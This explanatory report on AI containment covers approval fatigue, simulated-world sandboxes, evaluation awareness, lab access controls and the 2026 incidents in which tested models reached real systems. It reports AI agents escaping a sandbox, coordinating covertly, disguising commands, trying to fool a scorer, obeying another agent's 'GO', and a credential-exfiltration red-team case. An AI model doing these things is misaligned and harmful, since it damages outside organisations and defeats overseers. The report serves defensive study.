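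Claude Code can also leave many approvals to a second AI model. This model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If 10 commands in 1,000 went too far, it would stop about 8 of them, along with about 4 harmless ones. A person who had only those 12 to review could check each one carefully, but nobody would look at the 2 that got through. Having fewer alarms also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. One of the containment failures of 2026 involved a decision not to stop an evaluation after an alert.

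These figures come from the company itself and describe customers working on their own projects. Operators guarding a dangerous system might well be more careful. But they would also have to approve a long series of harmless requests while watching for a rare harmful one, and attention tends to fade during that kind of work.

### A deceived employee

In February 2026, as part of an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a fellow employee into running a task in Claude Code. The request looked ordinary, but the task included an instruction to send the employee's login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of the task.

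The 25 repeats tested the model, but only one employee took part, so the exercise does not show how often employees fall for such requests. It does show how little protection remained after that one mistake. The model's safeguards depend heavily on what the user wants, and here the harmful instruction came from the user. Anthropic believes a human contractor would have followed it too. It concludes that only technical limits would have worked, namely blocking the outgoing data whatever the reason for sending it, and keeping the credentials where Claude could not read them.

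The harmful text remained a risk after the exercise. When staff shared it in Anthropic's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's AI agents read that chat and might follow its instructions. Staff then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. A laboratory that circulates a contained model's output for analysis could have the same problem.

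In this exercise, a person wrote the deceptive request and the model carried it out. In a containment failure, a model could instead write a misleading report that an operator acts on. The persuasion experiments suggest that readers would often miss the deception. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a partner's claims were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. But participants were judging political claims in a short chat, and an engineer checking a familiar network rule should do better.

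### Which remedy suits which failure?

One way to distinguish these failures is to imagine telling the operator exactly what they approved. A persuaded operator would say they meant to approve it. The employee in Anthropic's exercise would presumably say they would have refused if they had known. An operator with approval fatigue would admit they hadn't really read the request.

Giving a persuaded operator more information about the action doesn't help much, because they already understand it. A second approver who has never talked to the system helps more, and so does a delay long enough for the operator to reconsider. Limits on the length and speed of the system's messages would also help, but the system would still be about as persuasive as a very good human debater.

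Delaying a decision does little to help a deceived operator, who will probably still believe the false description the next day. The operator needs independent evidence, such as the result of a trial run on a machine with nothing valuable on it. If the operator can't judge that evidence, a fixed technical limit is safer than a request for approval.

Anthropic used such a limit in Claude Cowork, a product for office workers who may not understand the commands it runs. In the first version, the whole assistant ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to grant an exception, so a tired or deceived user could not approve one. Anthropic later moved part of the assistant outside because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, but the code the assistant runs stays inside. A laboratory could use the same approach for many routine actions, although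 its engineers will sometimes need to open the sandbox to repair it.

The remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people for fewer decisions, which can conflict with the remedies for persuasion and deception. If a laboratory requires two people to approve every request, both may start approving out of habit. Longer explanations can help an approver spot a misleading request, but if the AI system writes them, they also give a persuasive system more room to argue its case. A laboratory would probably do best to save two-person approval for the few actions that open the boundary or can't be undone, and let fixed rules decide the rest.

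## What does a simulated world add to containment?

Waiting periods, second approvers and limits on message length are designed for a system that knows it has operators and can try to influence them. Another approach is to keep the system from learning this by confining it to a simulated environment, a sandbox that presents an artificial world in place of real systems. The system would then not know that there was anyone to persuade or anywhere to escape to, and its operators would be the only link between its world and the real one.

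### Chalmers's leakproof world

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that people create AI that surpasses them, and later AI that far surpasses them, inside virtual worlds that they build and monitor. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, his rules were to create the AI in a simulated world, include no "red pills", allow no external input and go slowly. A red pill, named after the one in the film *The Matrix*, is anything inside the world that lets an inhabitant leave it.

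Chalmers developed the idea in 2010 and concluded that a perfectly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the world for it to be useful, and what they see can affect what they do. He therefore paid as much attention to the information entering the world as to the information leaving it. A superintelligent system that had read human writing could work out what moves people and then behave in ways that led its observers to release it, even if it never spoke to them. Chalmers proposed that the builders not talk to the system or give it information about humans. They would also minimize oddities in the world's design, from which the system might learn something about its designers.

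Observers' access should be restricted too, because they can break these rules from outside. Anyone who can type a message into the world can tell the system in one sentence that its world is simulated. Someone who can only watch might still become attached to an inhabitant, or see a simulated scientist close to curing a real disease and want to help. Watching the world, changing it and releasing something from it should be separate permissions, held by different people where possible.

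Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave the simulation would almost certainly succeed. He had more hope for containing the less capable systems that would come before it. People could study these systems for a while without giving them any control over the real world, and could slow the simulation down while doing so. If the systems proved benign, people could allow limited communication first and wider access later.

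### Cannell's simbox

In 2022 Jacob Cannell made a more detailed proposal in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. His "simbox" (simulation sandbox) is a world for testing whether an AI design produces agents that are both capable and altruistic. The agents grow up in a historical or fantasy setting, where magic takes the place of technology, and have no words for computation or simulation. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model.

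Cannell argues that a powerful mind poses little escape risk without the knowledge of a technological civilization. If John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might have become a philosopher like Plato, but he would more likely have been a farmer.

Information in a simbox generally flows only outwards. Human judges score how altruistically the agents behave, but the agents never see the scores or learn from them, so they can't learn to please the judges. For most agents, nothing leaves the simulated world except perhaps a score. Cannell would transfer a whole agent out only if the expected benefit justified the risk.

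Cannell sees little danger in letting the public watch a simbox like a television programme. Letting people play characters in it is riskier, because players have their own motives, although he thinks the first agents may need some careful human guidance. Chalmers's argument suggests more caution about spectators, mainly because he was worried about a superintelligence that could exploit slight clues about its observers, whereas Cannell expects his agents to have almost no clues. If Cannell is wrong about how much the agents could infer, a television audience would give them far more people to influence than a laboratory's staff would.

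Cannell worries less about escape than about agents who believe someone is judging them. An agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death has a selfish reason to behave well, and testers can't easily tell such behaviour from altruism. He therefore wants simulated worlds whose religions promise no such reward.

One weakness of the proposal is that a simbox mostly tests a design, not the finished system. Developers would eventually train a successful design on human knowledge to make it useful. Good behaviour in a world of magic is only indirect evidence of how the same design would behave once it knew about computers, money and its own developers.

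### Virtual inputs or a virtual brain?

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues describe two ways to hide the real world from a system. The easier is to make only its inputs and actions virtual. For example, a program that learns to play Atari games sees and affects nothing but the game, but it runs on an ordinary computer outside the game. Babcock and colleagues class this as medium containment if the virtual environment contains as few clues about the outside as possible.

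The harder way is to put all of the system's computation inside the virtual world as well. If the Atari player worked this way, its "brain" would be built out of objects in the game. Developers would also need a mathematical guarantee that no one could deduce anything significant about the real world, even from a complete description of the virtual one. Babcock and colleagues would count this as heavy containment.

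Where a system's computation takes place matters if the system can examine its own workings. A system that runs on an ordinary computer might notice delays or errors that come from the real machine. If its computation took place entirely inside the virtual world, it would ideally detect only that world. Chalmers considered a similar pair of designs and noted that simulating physics in enough detail to include a brain would take enormous computing power.

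Babcock and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain the guarantee, because it would have to rule out every inference a very intelligent system could draw. Experts disagree about how much such a system could infer. The guidelines cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a tiny amount of data might reveal much of how the world works. They contrast it with the view of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that learning about the world takes a great deal of gradual observation.

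They were more optimistic about hiding information in general. Security engineers usually distrust secrecy as a defence, because attackers can study a product once it is in use. But researchers who contain an AI control everything it learns from, which gives them an advantage.

### Language models already know about the world

That advantage mostly disappears with language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human text, which describes computers, companies, AI researchers and, presumably, proposals for containing AI. Nobody can hide the existence of the outside world from such a model. Cannell advised against trying his method on an AI that had absorbed much of the internet and knew about simulations. He thought such an AI might be hard to contain, and that its awareness would spoil the test.

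Testers can still hide what the mock-company test is meant to measure, even if the model knows that UK AISI exists. However, the OpenClaw experiment showed how hard such details are to hide.

A simulation is also useful when it doesn't hide the real world from the model. It provides harmless targets, as long as the network boundary holds, and lets testers record every command and any reasoning the model writes down before acting.

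Testers can also repeat a trial and change one detail, which can reveal patterns that a single real-world incident could not. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives an example from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it scored above a certain threshold. In the other version, they told it that it would not be deployed if it scored below the threshold. As training went on, the model showed more signs of awareness that it was in a test, but only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly.

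### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a containment problem because containment includes observing a system's behaviour reliably. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, testers can keep it fully inside the sandbox and still wrongly conclude that it would behave well outside tests.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to make it more capable and came before any safety training. During this training, in tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of runs in which it wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the researchers had not trained it on tests of that kind. In tests of its abilities, the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply begun to call everything a test of its behaviour.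 OpenAI says more recent training runs have shown a similar increase in a broader kind of reasoning, about how someone might be grading or monitoring the model.

These figures cover only what a model writes down. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

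The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' families, the newest model scored highest, so models released since then may well do better. However, the real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble typical conversations with a company's products. A model that can recognize a test when asked might also never do so unprompted.

It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. The o3 researchers found that the model's statements that it was in a test affected how often it misbehaved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such statements had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models. Both results could be true of different models, since another study the paper cites found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

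A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. One of the o3 tests strongly pushed the model to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and release, the rate of misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about grading and monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its other reasons.

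Making simulations more realistic may not solve the problem. The o3 researchers initially thought that the model was trying to work out whether a scenario was real or fake, but *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that this question didn't seem especially important to the model. Over the course of training, the model gave more weight to hints about what would earn a reward than to direct instructions. A perfectly realistic mock company could still contain such hints.

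Another possible remedy is to change the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it would with real users. Only people with access to the model's internals can do this. Without a remedy, test results may be impossible to interpret. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

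### Models that mistake the real world for a test

The opposite error, in which a model wrongly believes it is in a simulation, is more dangerous for everyone outside the sandbox because the model may do things to real systems that it would otherwise avoid. Li and colleagues note that models might behave badly in a test because they realize that their actions have no consequences. A model that mistook a real system for a test would have the same reason to behave badly, but its actions would have consequences.

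Models can easily mistake real work for a test, at least when asked whether it is one. In another part of the EvalDetectBench study, six models judged transcripts of real coding sessions, and about half of their answers called the sessions tests. The questions may have encouraged this by raising the possibility of a test.

Testers can also cause the error themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its prompts had wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence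 that the targets were real.

Telling a model that nothing is real removes one of its main reasons for caution, the risk of hurting somebody. This does no harm while the network boundary holds, because the statement is true. If the boundary fails, the statement becomes false just when the model's caution is the only protection left.

In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 tests accidentally give the model a route to a real company's computers. A model that is unsure whether its targets are real stops in 9 of those 10 cases, so there is one real break-in. A model that has been assured that everything is fake stops in only 3, so there are seven break-ins, even though the network is equally secure.

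Testers have a reason to tell a model that a test is simulated. A model that thinks it might be attacking a real company may refuse, and the testers would then learn little about what it can do. It would be safer for testers to list the machines the model may attack and tell it to stop if it reaches anything else. This gives the model permission to attack the mock company without claiming that everything it can reach is fake.

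The more closely a mock company resembles a real one, the less likely a model is to recognize the test, but the harder it is for the model to notice if it reaches a real company by mistake. Models that often encounter convincing fakes might also learn to assume that convincing targets are fake. Testers who want realistic simulations therefore need to be especially careful about the network boundary.

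Teams that run models in simulated worlds also need to control who may tell the model what is real. The researcher who writes "you have no internet access" in a prompt may not be the engineer who sets the network rules, and may work for a different organization. Before each run, someone should test the connection from inside the sandbox and check that the result matches the prompt.

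## How do laboratories restrict and monitor access inside the company?

Suppose a researcher has a good reason to test her laboratory's unreleased model, with its refusals reduced, against the mock company. The laboratory has to let her run this test without letting her, or anyone using her account, do much else with the model. It could do so in eight steps: an identity check, a role assignment, an approval, temporary credentials, confined execution, logging, review and revocation of access. This sequence combines ordinary security practice with measures that AI companies describe separately.

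### One request from login to revocation

The identity check stops a stranger with a stolen password. Adding a code from a phone helps less than people might expect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, says that criminals charge about $400 a month for phishing services that can get past such codes. Physical security keys, which employees plug into their computers, resist phishing much better.

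The researcher's role limits the damage she could do by mistake or a thief could do with her account. It might let her send tasks to the model but not copy its weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the weights. Exceptions to these limits are dangerous. Experts told RAND that some administrators and legal staff have emergency "break glass" access to very sensitive material, which bypasses many other defences.

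Approval by a second person stops one employee from turning off refusals carelessly or for a bad reason. The approver could use the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company wrote for outside testers and says it also follows internally. Testers should confirm that the sandbox is sealed and state its limits as instructions in the prompt. They should also check that the task is solvable, because agents stuck on an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

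Least privilege can apply to safeguards as well as to people, so the approver should also ask which safeguards need to be off. A test of hacking ability may require a model that doesn't refuse to hack, but it doesn't obviously require removing the model's instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and tools could cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%.

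An approval step only works if no one can run a model with weaker safeguards without asking. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report also covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic says it is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

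Once someone approves the request, the researcher receives credentials that work only for this model and this sandbox. They expire when the test is due to end, so they are useless to anyone who steals them after that. Standing access, by contrast, stays in place whether or not anyone needs it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has reduced standing privileges in its research systems. Anthropic says that fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems containing weights or customer data.

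Confined execution keeps the model's commands inside the mock company. The credentials for calling the model should stay outside the sandbox, where the model can't read them. The sandbox also needs protection from unauthorized changes. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes requiring more than one person to approve code before it enters the branch that OpenAI uses to deploy its infrastructure.

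The audit log prevents the researcher and the model from hiding what happened. An automated monitor can also use it to act during the run. Someone who isn't waiting for the run's results should review the monitor's alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

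When a test ends, the laboratory revokes the credentials, wipes the sandbox and turns the model's refusals back on so that temporary permissions don't become permanent. If something goes wrong during the test, someone on duty needs the authority to do all this even if the researcher objects.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during an authorized test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report that August, OpenAI described changes across its research systems, some still in progress.

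Research systems can now contact only a short list of approved destinations. OpenAI prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, but they may use a service that supplies stored copies of web material for specific tasks. It is also adding controls to prevent a workload from changing its own network boundary. These controls address the problem Saltzer and Schroeder raised with O'Hara's file, where anyone who could change the access rules could give themselves access.

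High-risk code must run inside a virtual machine with two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. An agent that gets past the sandbox's controls should still be unable to reach the internet. The second layer helps much less if it has the same flaw as the first.

OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the incident occurred. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, the company now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning and tests that use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the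 monitored models.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which makes pausing the fail-safe default. But a run could continue for an hour even if staff meet both targets, and an agent can do a lot in that time. The company is working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

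OpenAI is also centralizing its incident response. A new protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The protocol matters because one of OpenAI's teams noticed warning signs in May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders handling a related security incident in July.

The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Anyone who copies the encrypted weights also needs a key to use them, so the company can concentrate on guarding the keys. Withdrawing the model from research goes further, because it also keeps out employees who might have a good reason to use the model. This presumably makes it harder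 to investigate the model's behaviour by running it again, although investigators can still study records of earlier runs.

### Conditions for working on Astra

OpenAI set stricter conditions for internal work on GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, before Astra's release, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the conditions, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and monitoring of all use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet them.

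The monitoring rule for Astra covers all use with tools, not just training and tests, so it would apply to a researcher who only wanted the model to fix some code. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on 28 August after putting new requirements in place, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

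In its system card for Astra, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI also mentions encrypting checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. An access list that covers only the finished model would leave these copies exposed, and a late checkpoint may be almost as capable.

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's August post, published after Claude models accessed real systems during tests, describes a classifier the company built to detect attempts to escape a sandbox or unexpected internet access. The classifier is a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. It blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delay in OpenAI's alert process, but a false alarm ends a legitimate test, and the classifier can only block attempts it recognizes.

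Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach something forbidden. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

Some of Anthropic's reforms began before the incidents. In April 2026 its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic concedes that this work left out evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

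### Which claims have outsiders checked?

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its account of the attack and suggest improvements. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, separately investigated why the models behaved as they did. Confirming what happened in July does not show whether the new controls work.

| Claim | Who has checked it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of the July attack | CrowdStrike validated key findings; METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour |
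| OpenAI's new network limits, sandboxes and shutdown tools | OpenAI's own account, with advice from CrowdStrike |
| OpenAI's current monitors would have caught the attack early | OpenAI's own retrospective test |
| Anthropic's models did not break through its sandbox software | Anthropic's own review |
| Anthropic's analysis of its July incidents | As of 31 August, Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR |

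OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves particular caution because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), researchers used what they had learned from the investigation to improve the monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitors should therefore do well on that attack, but their performance on an unfamiliar one is harder to predict.

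OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board also oversee the reforms, but both belong to the organization. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic added this power in version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages serious risks. The power doesn't guarantee that a review takes place or covers a particular security control.

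### RAND's security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop from stealing a model's weights. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, and its levels provide a common scale for comparing security, which makes vague claims about "strong protection" easier to test.

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
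| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of a model's weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. In 2024, RAND thought it was infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an early attempt to turn RAND's top security level into requirements for data centres.

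Laboratories don't publish their security levels (SLs). A speaker in the talk *Security* estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, an operation by a determined state could probably succeed. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, says the company may be unable to meet its own higher security requirements without outside help. It cites RAND's view that protection against state attackers requires help from the national security community.

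### Theft and misuse need different controls

RAND's security levels concern theft, and its report explicitly excludes misuse of a running model through a legitimate interface. A laboratory could reach SL5 and still not prevent an employee from misusing a model in this way.

Theft is worse in one respect because it cannot be undone. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, without filters or logs, and the laboratory cannot revoke their access. They also avoid most of the cost of building the model. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens.

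Laboratories can make model weights harder to steal by limiting bandwidth, because the files are large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the laboratory limits the connection out of its data centre to 1 megabyte per second, copying them out would take at least 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a 10-kilobyte set of instructions for an attack would pass through the same connection in a hundredth of a second.

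To prevent misuse, the laboratory has to consider both what the operator asks and what the model does. The researcher with permission to run the mock-company test might change the target to a real firm. She could do this without copying the weights, and a security key would only confirm her identity. The protections against this are her limited role, the second approval, the network boundary and live monitoring. The July attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on stolen weights either, because it began in a test that OpenAI had authorized.

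Theft and misuse overlap when a thief steals an employee's credentials. In RAND's example, the thief uses them to remove limits on how many questions a customer can ask, which could help the customer train a copycat model on the answers. A short access list and credentials that expire protect against both.

### AI agents as operators

AI agents can also hold rights at an interface. The researcher might ask a coding agent to build the mock company and start the runs. If it uses her login, it has all her rights, including ones the job doesn't require. The log records its actions under her name, and the laboratory can't lock it out without locking her out too. Giving the agent its own identity, with credentials that last for one session, solves these problems.

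Sharing one credential among many agents creates a similar difficulty. If 500 test runs share a credential and one misuses it, the log might not show which run was responsible, and cancelling the credential would interrupt all 500. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential to download software from an internal server. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

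Separate credentials help less if agents can give them to each other, as some of OpenAI's agents did with credentials they found. A server should also check that a credential comes from the machine that is supposed to hold it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic similarly keeps the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a token with narrower rights for a single session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's access.

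Anthropic strengthened this arrangement after someone outside the company reported a flaw. Hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to send a user's documents to a stranger's account on Anthropic's service. The network rules allowed the connection because Claude needs that service to work. Anthropic added a checkpoint that blocks requests unless they carry the session's own token, so the system now checks the account as well as the destination.

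Agents also need a reliable way to check who can authorize their actions. During the July attack, an OpenAI agent paused before an action it had flagged as possibly unauthorized. It continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO". OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, but a technical check on approvals would still help if that training failed.

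Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have a fully separate identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend. In one possible blend, the laboratory would record both the agent and the person it acts for, and allow only actions that both are permitted to take. It could then give a trusted engineer's agent fewer permissions than the engineer.

### When isolation blocks the view

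Companies often monitor their computers with endpoint detection software, which looks for suspicious programs and behaviour. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't detect what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept out the monitoring software, which could detect only that a virtual machine was running. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Administrators can learn from a log that data has left, but not in time to stop it.

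A model that gained control of its sandbox might disable or deceive monitoring software installed inside it. Monitoring from outside is safer but reveals less. UK AISI's testers can record every command before it enters the sandbox, but they may miss what a program does after the model starts it. OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that host its sandboxes, along with decoys that trigger an alarm when an agent interferes with them.

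Companies sometimes accept weaker isolation to make programs easier to monitor. Anthropic moved certain add-on programs, which connect Claude to other software on the user's computer, out of Cowork's virtual machine. They had been harder to audit inside it, and some couldn't work there at all. Administrators now decide which of these programs to allow, as they would with other software. This may be reasonable for a product whose add-ons come from known suppliers, but a laboratory testing a dangerous model would have less reason to trust programs outside the sandbox.

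In *Guillotine* (2025), Mickens, Radway and Netravali, computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, propose addressing part of this problem by designing a hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage it runs on. A hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines and controls what they can reach. It can inspect a virtual machine from outside, but a capable model might also learn about the hypervisor by studying the hardware they share, for instance through small differences in timing, a modern version of Lampson's covert channels. The joint design is meant to give the model as little as possible to observe.

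This would be expensive. Laboratories would need specialized hardware, and separating components that normally share work would probably make them less efficient. A new generation of chips could also require new design and testing.

Guillotine also includes physical fail-safes in case the other protections fail, such as mechanically disconnecting network cables or flooding the data centre. Anyone on duty could reasonably be allowed to disconnect a cable, since a false alarm would mean losing only some work. Flooding the building would destroy the equipment, so it should require at least two people, who would have to be available within minutes at any time of day.

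## What did the containment failures of 2026 show about access control?

In 2026, AI models being tested attacked, or tried to attack, outside organizations and people from environments run by OpenAI, a contractor working for Anthropic, and UK AISI. Unlike the unauthorized use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, these failures all happened during authorized tests and didn't require an intruder. OpenAI's models broke through the boundary of their environment, Anthropic and its contractor left theirs open by mistake, and UK AISI opened its own deliberately.

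Stricter rules about who may set up, check and stop a test could probably have prevented or shortened most of the 2026 containment failures. Limiting who could use the models would have made almost no difference.

### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. It turned off its filters against hacking for the test. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they shared an internal server that supplied them with software. They used the server to post messages to each other and then to reach the internet.

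OpenAI's technical report shows that the trouble began weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages on the server and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server during an ExploitGym run | Responders investigated an alert; on-call staff advised against the need for a stop |
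| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, stopped ExploitGym and connected its agents to the intrusion |

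The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

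### Who could have stopped the test?

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. This information might have justified a stop, but when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed.

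It is unclear who had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, whereas Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they "determined" this. If the staff only advised, someone else may have made the decision, but OpenAI's description of the episode doesn't name anyone who received the advice or could have overruled it. The company's planned incident protocol covers who has this authority, which suggests that it wasn't clear enough in June.

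A stop on 27 June would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had kept the test off until it had sealed the environment. In early July, OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. If OpenAI had stopped the test earlier but made the same kind of repair, the attack might only have happened sooner. Permission to restart a test should therefore be guarded at least as carefully as permission to stop it. OpenAI could have required approval for the restart from someone who had read the June alert and asked for evidence that no other route was open. Even that person might have missed a flaw that the server's manufacturer didn't know about.

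After 8 July, authority to stop the test was little use because nobody knew there was a reason to stop it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the evaluation. The tests continued for a week after the break-in. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring sensors. A timely alert to someone who could end the run would have shortened the incident considerably.

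A responder would also have needed trustworthy records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded misleading commands. Network records kept outside the agents' environment would give a responder a second source.

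Limiting who could use the models would not have helped. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research prototype that led the attack, and they used it for authorized research. The agents' own access mattered more, because they had credentials for the shared server. Narrower permissions for the agents might have slowed them, but they found new routes after OpenAI withdrew the shared credentials.

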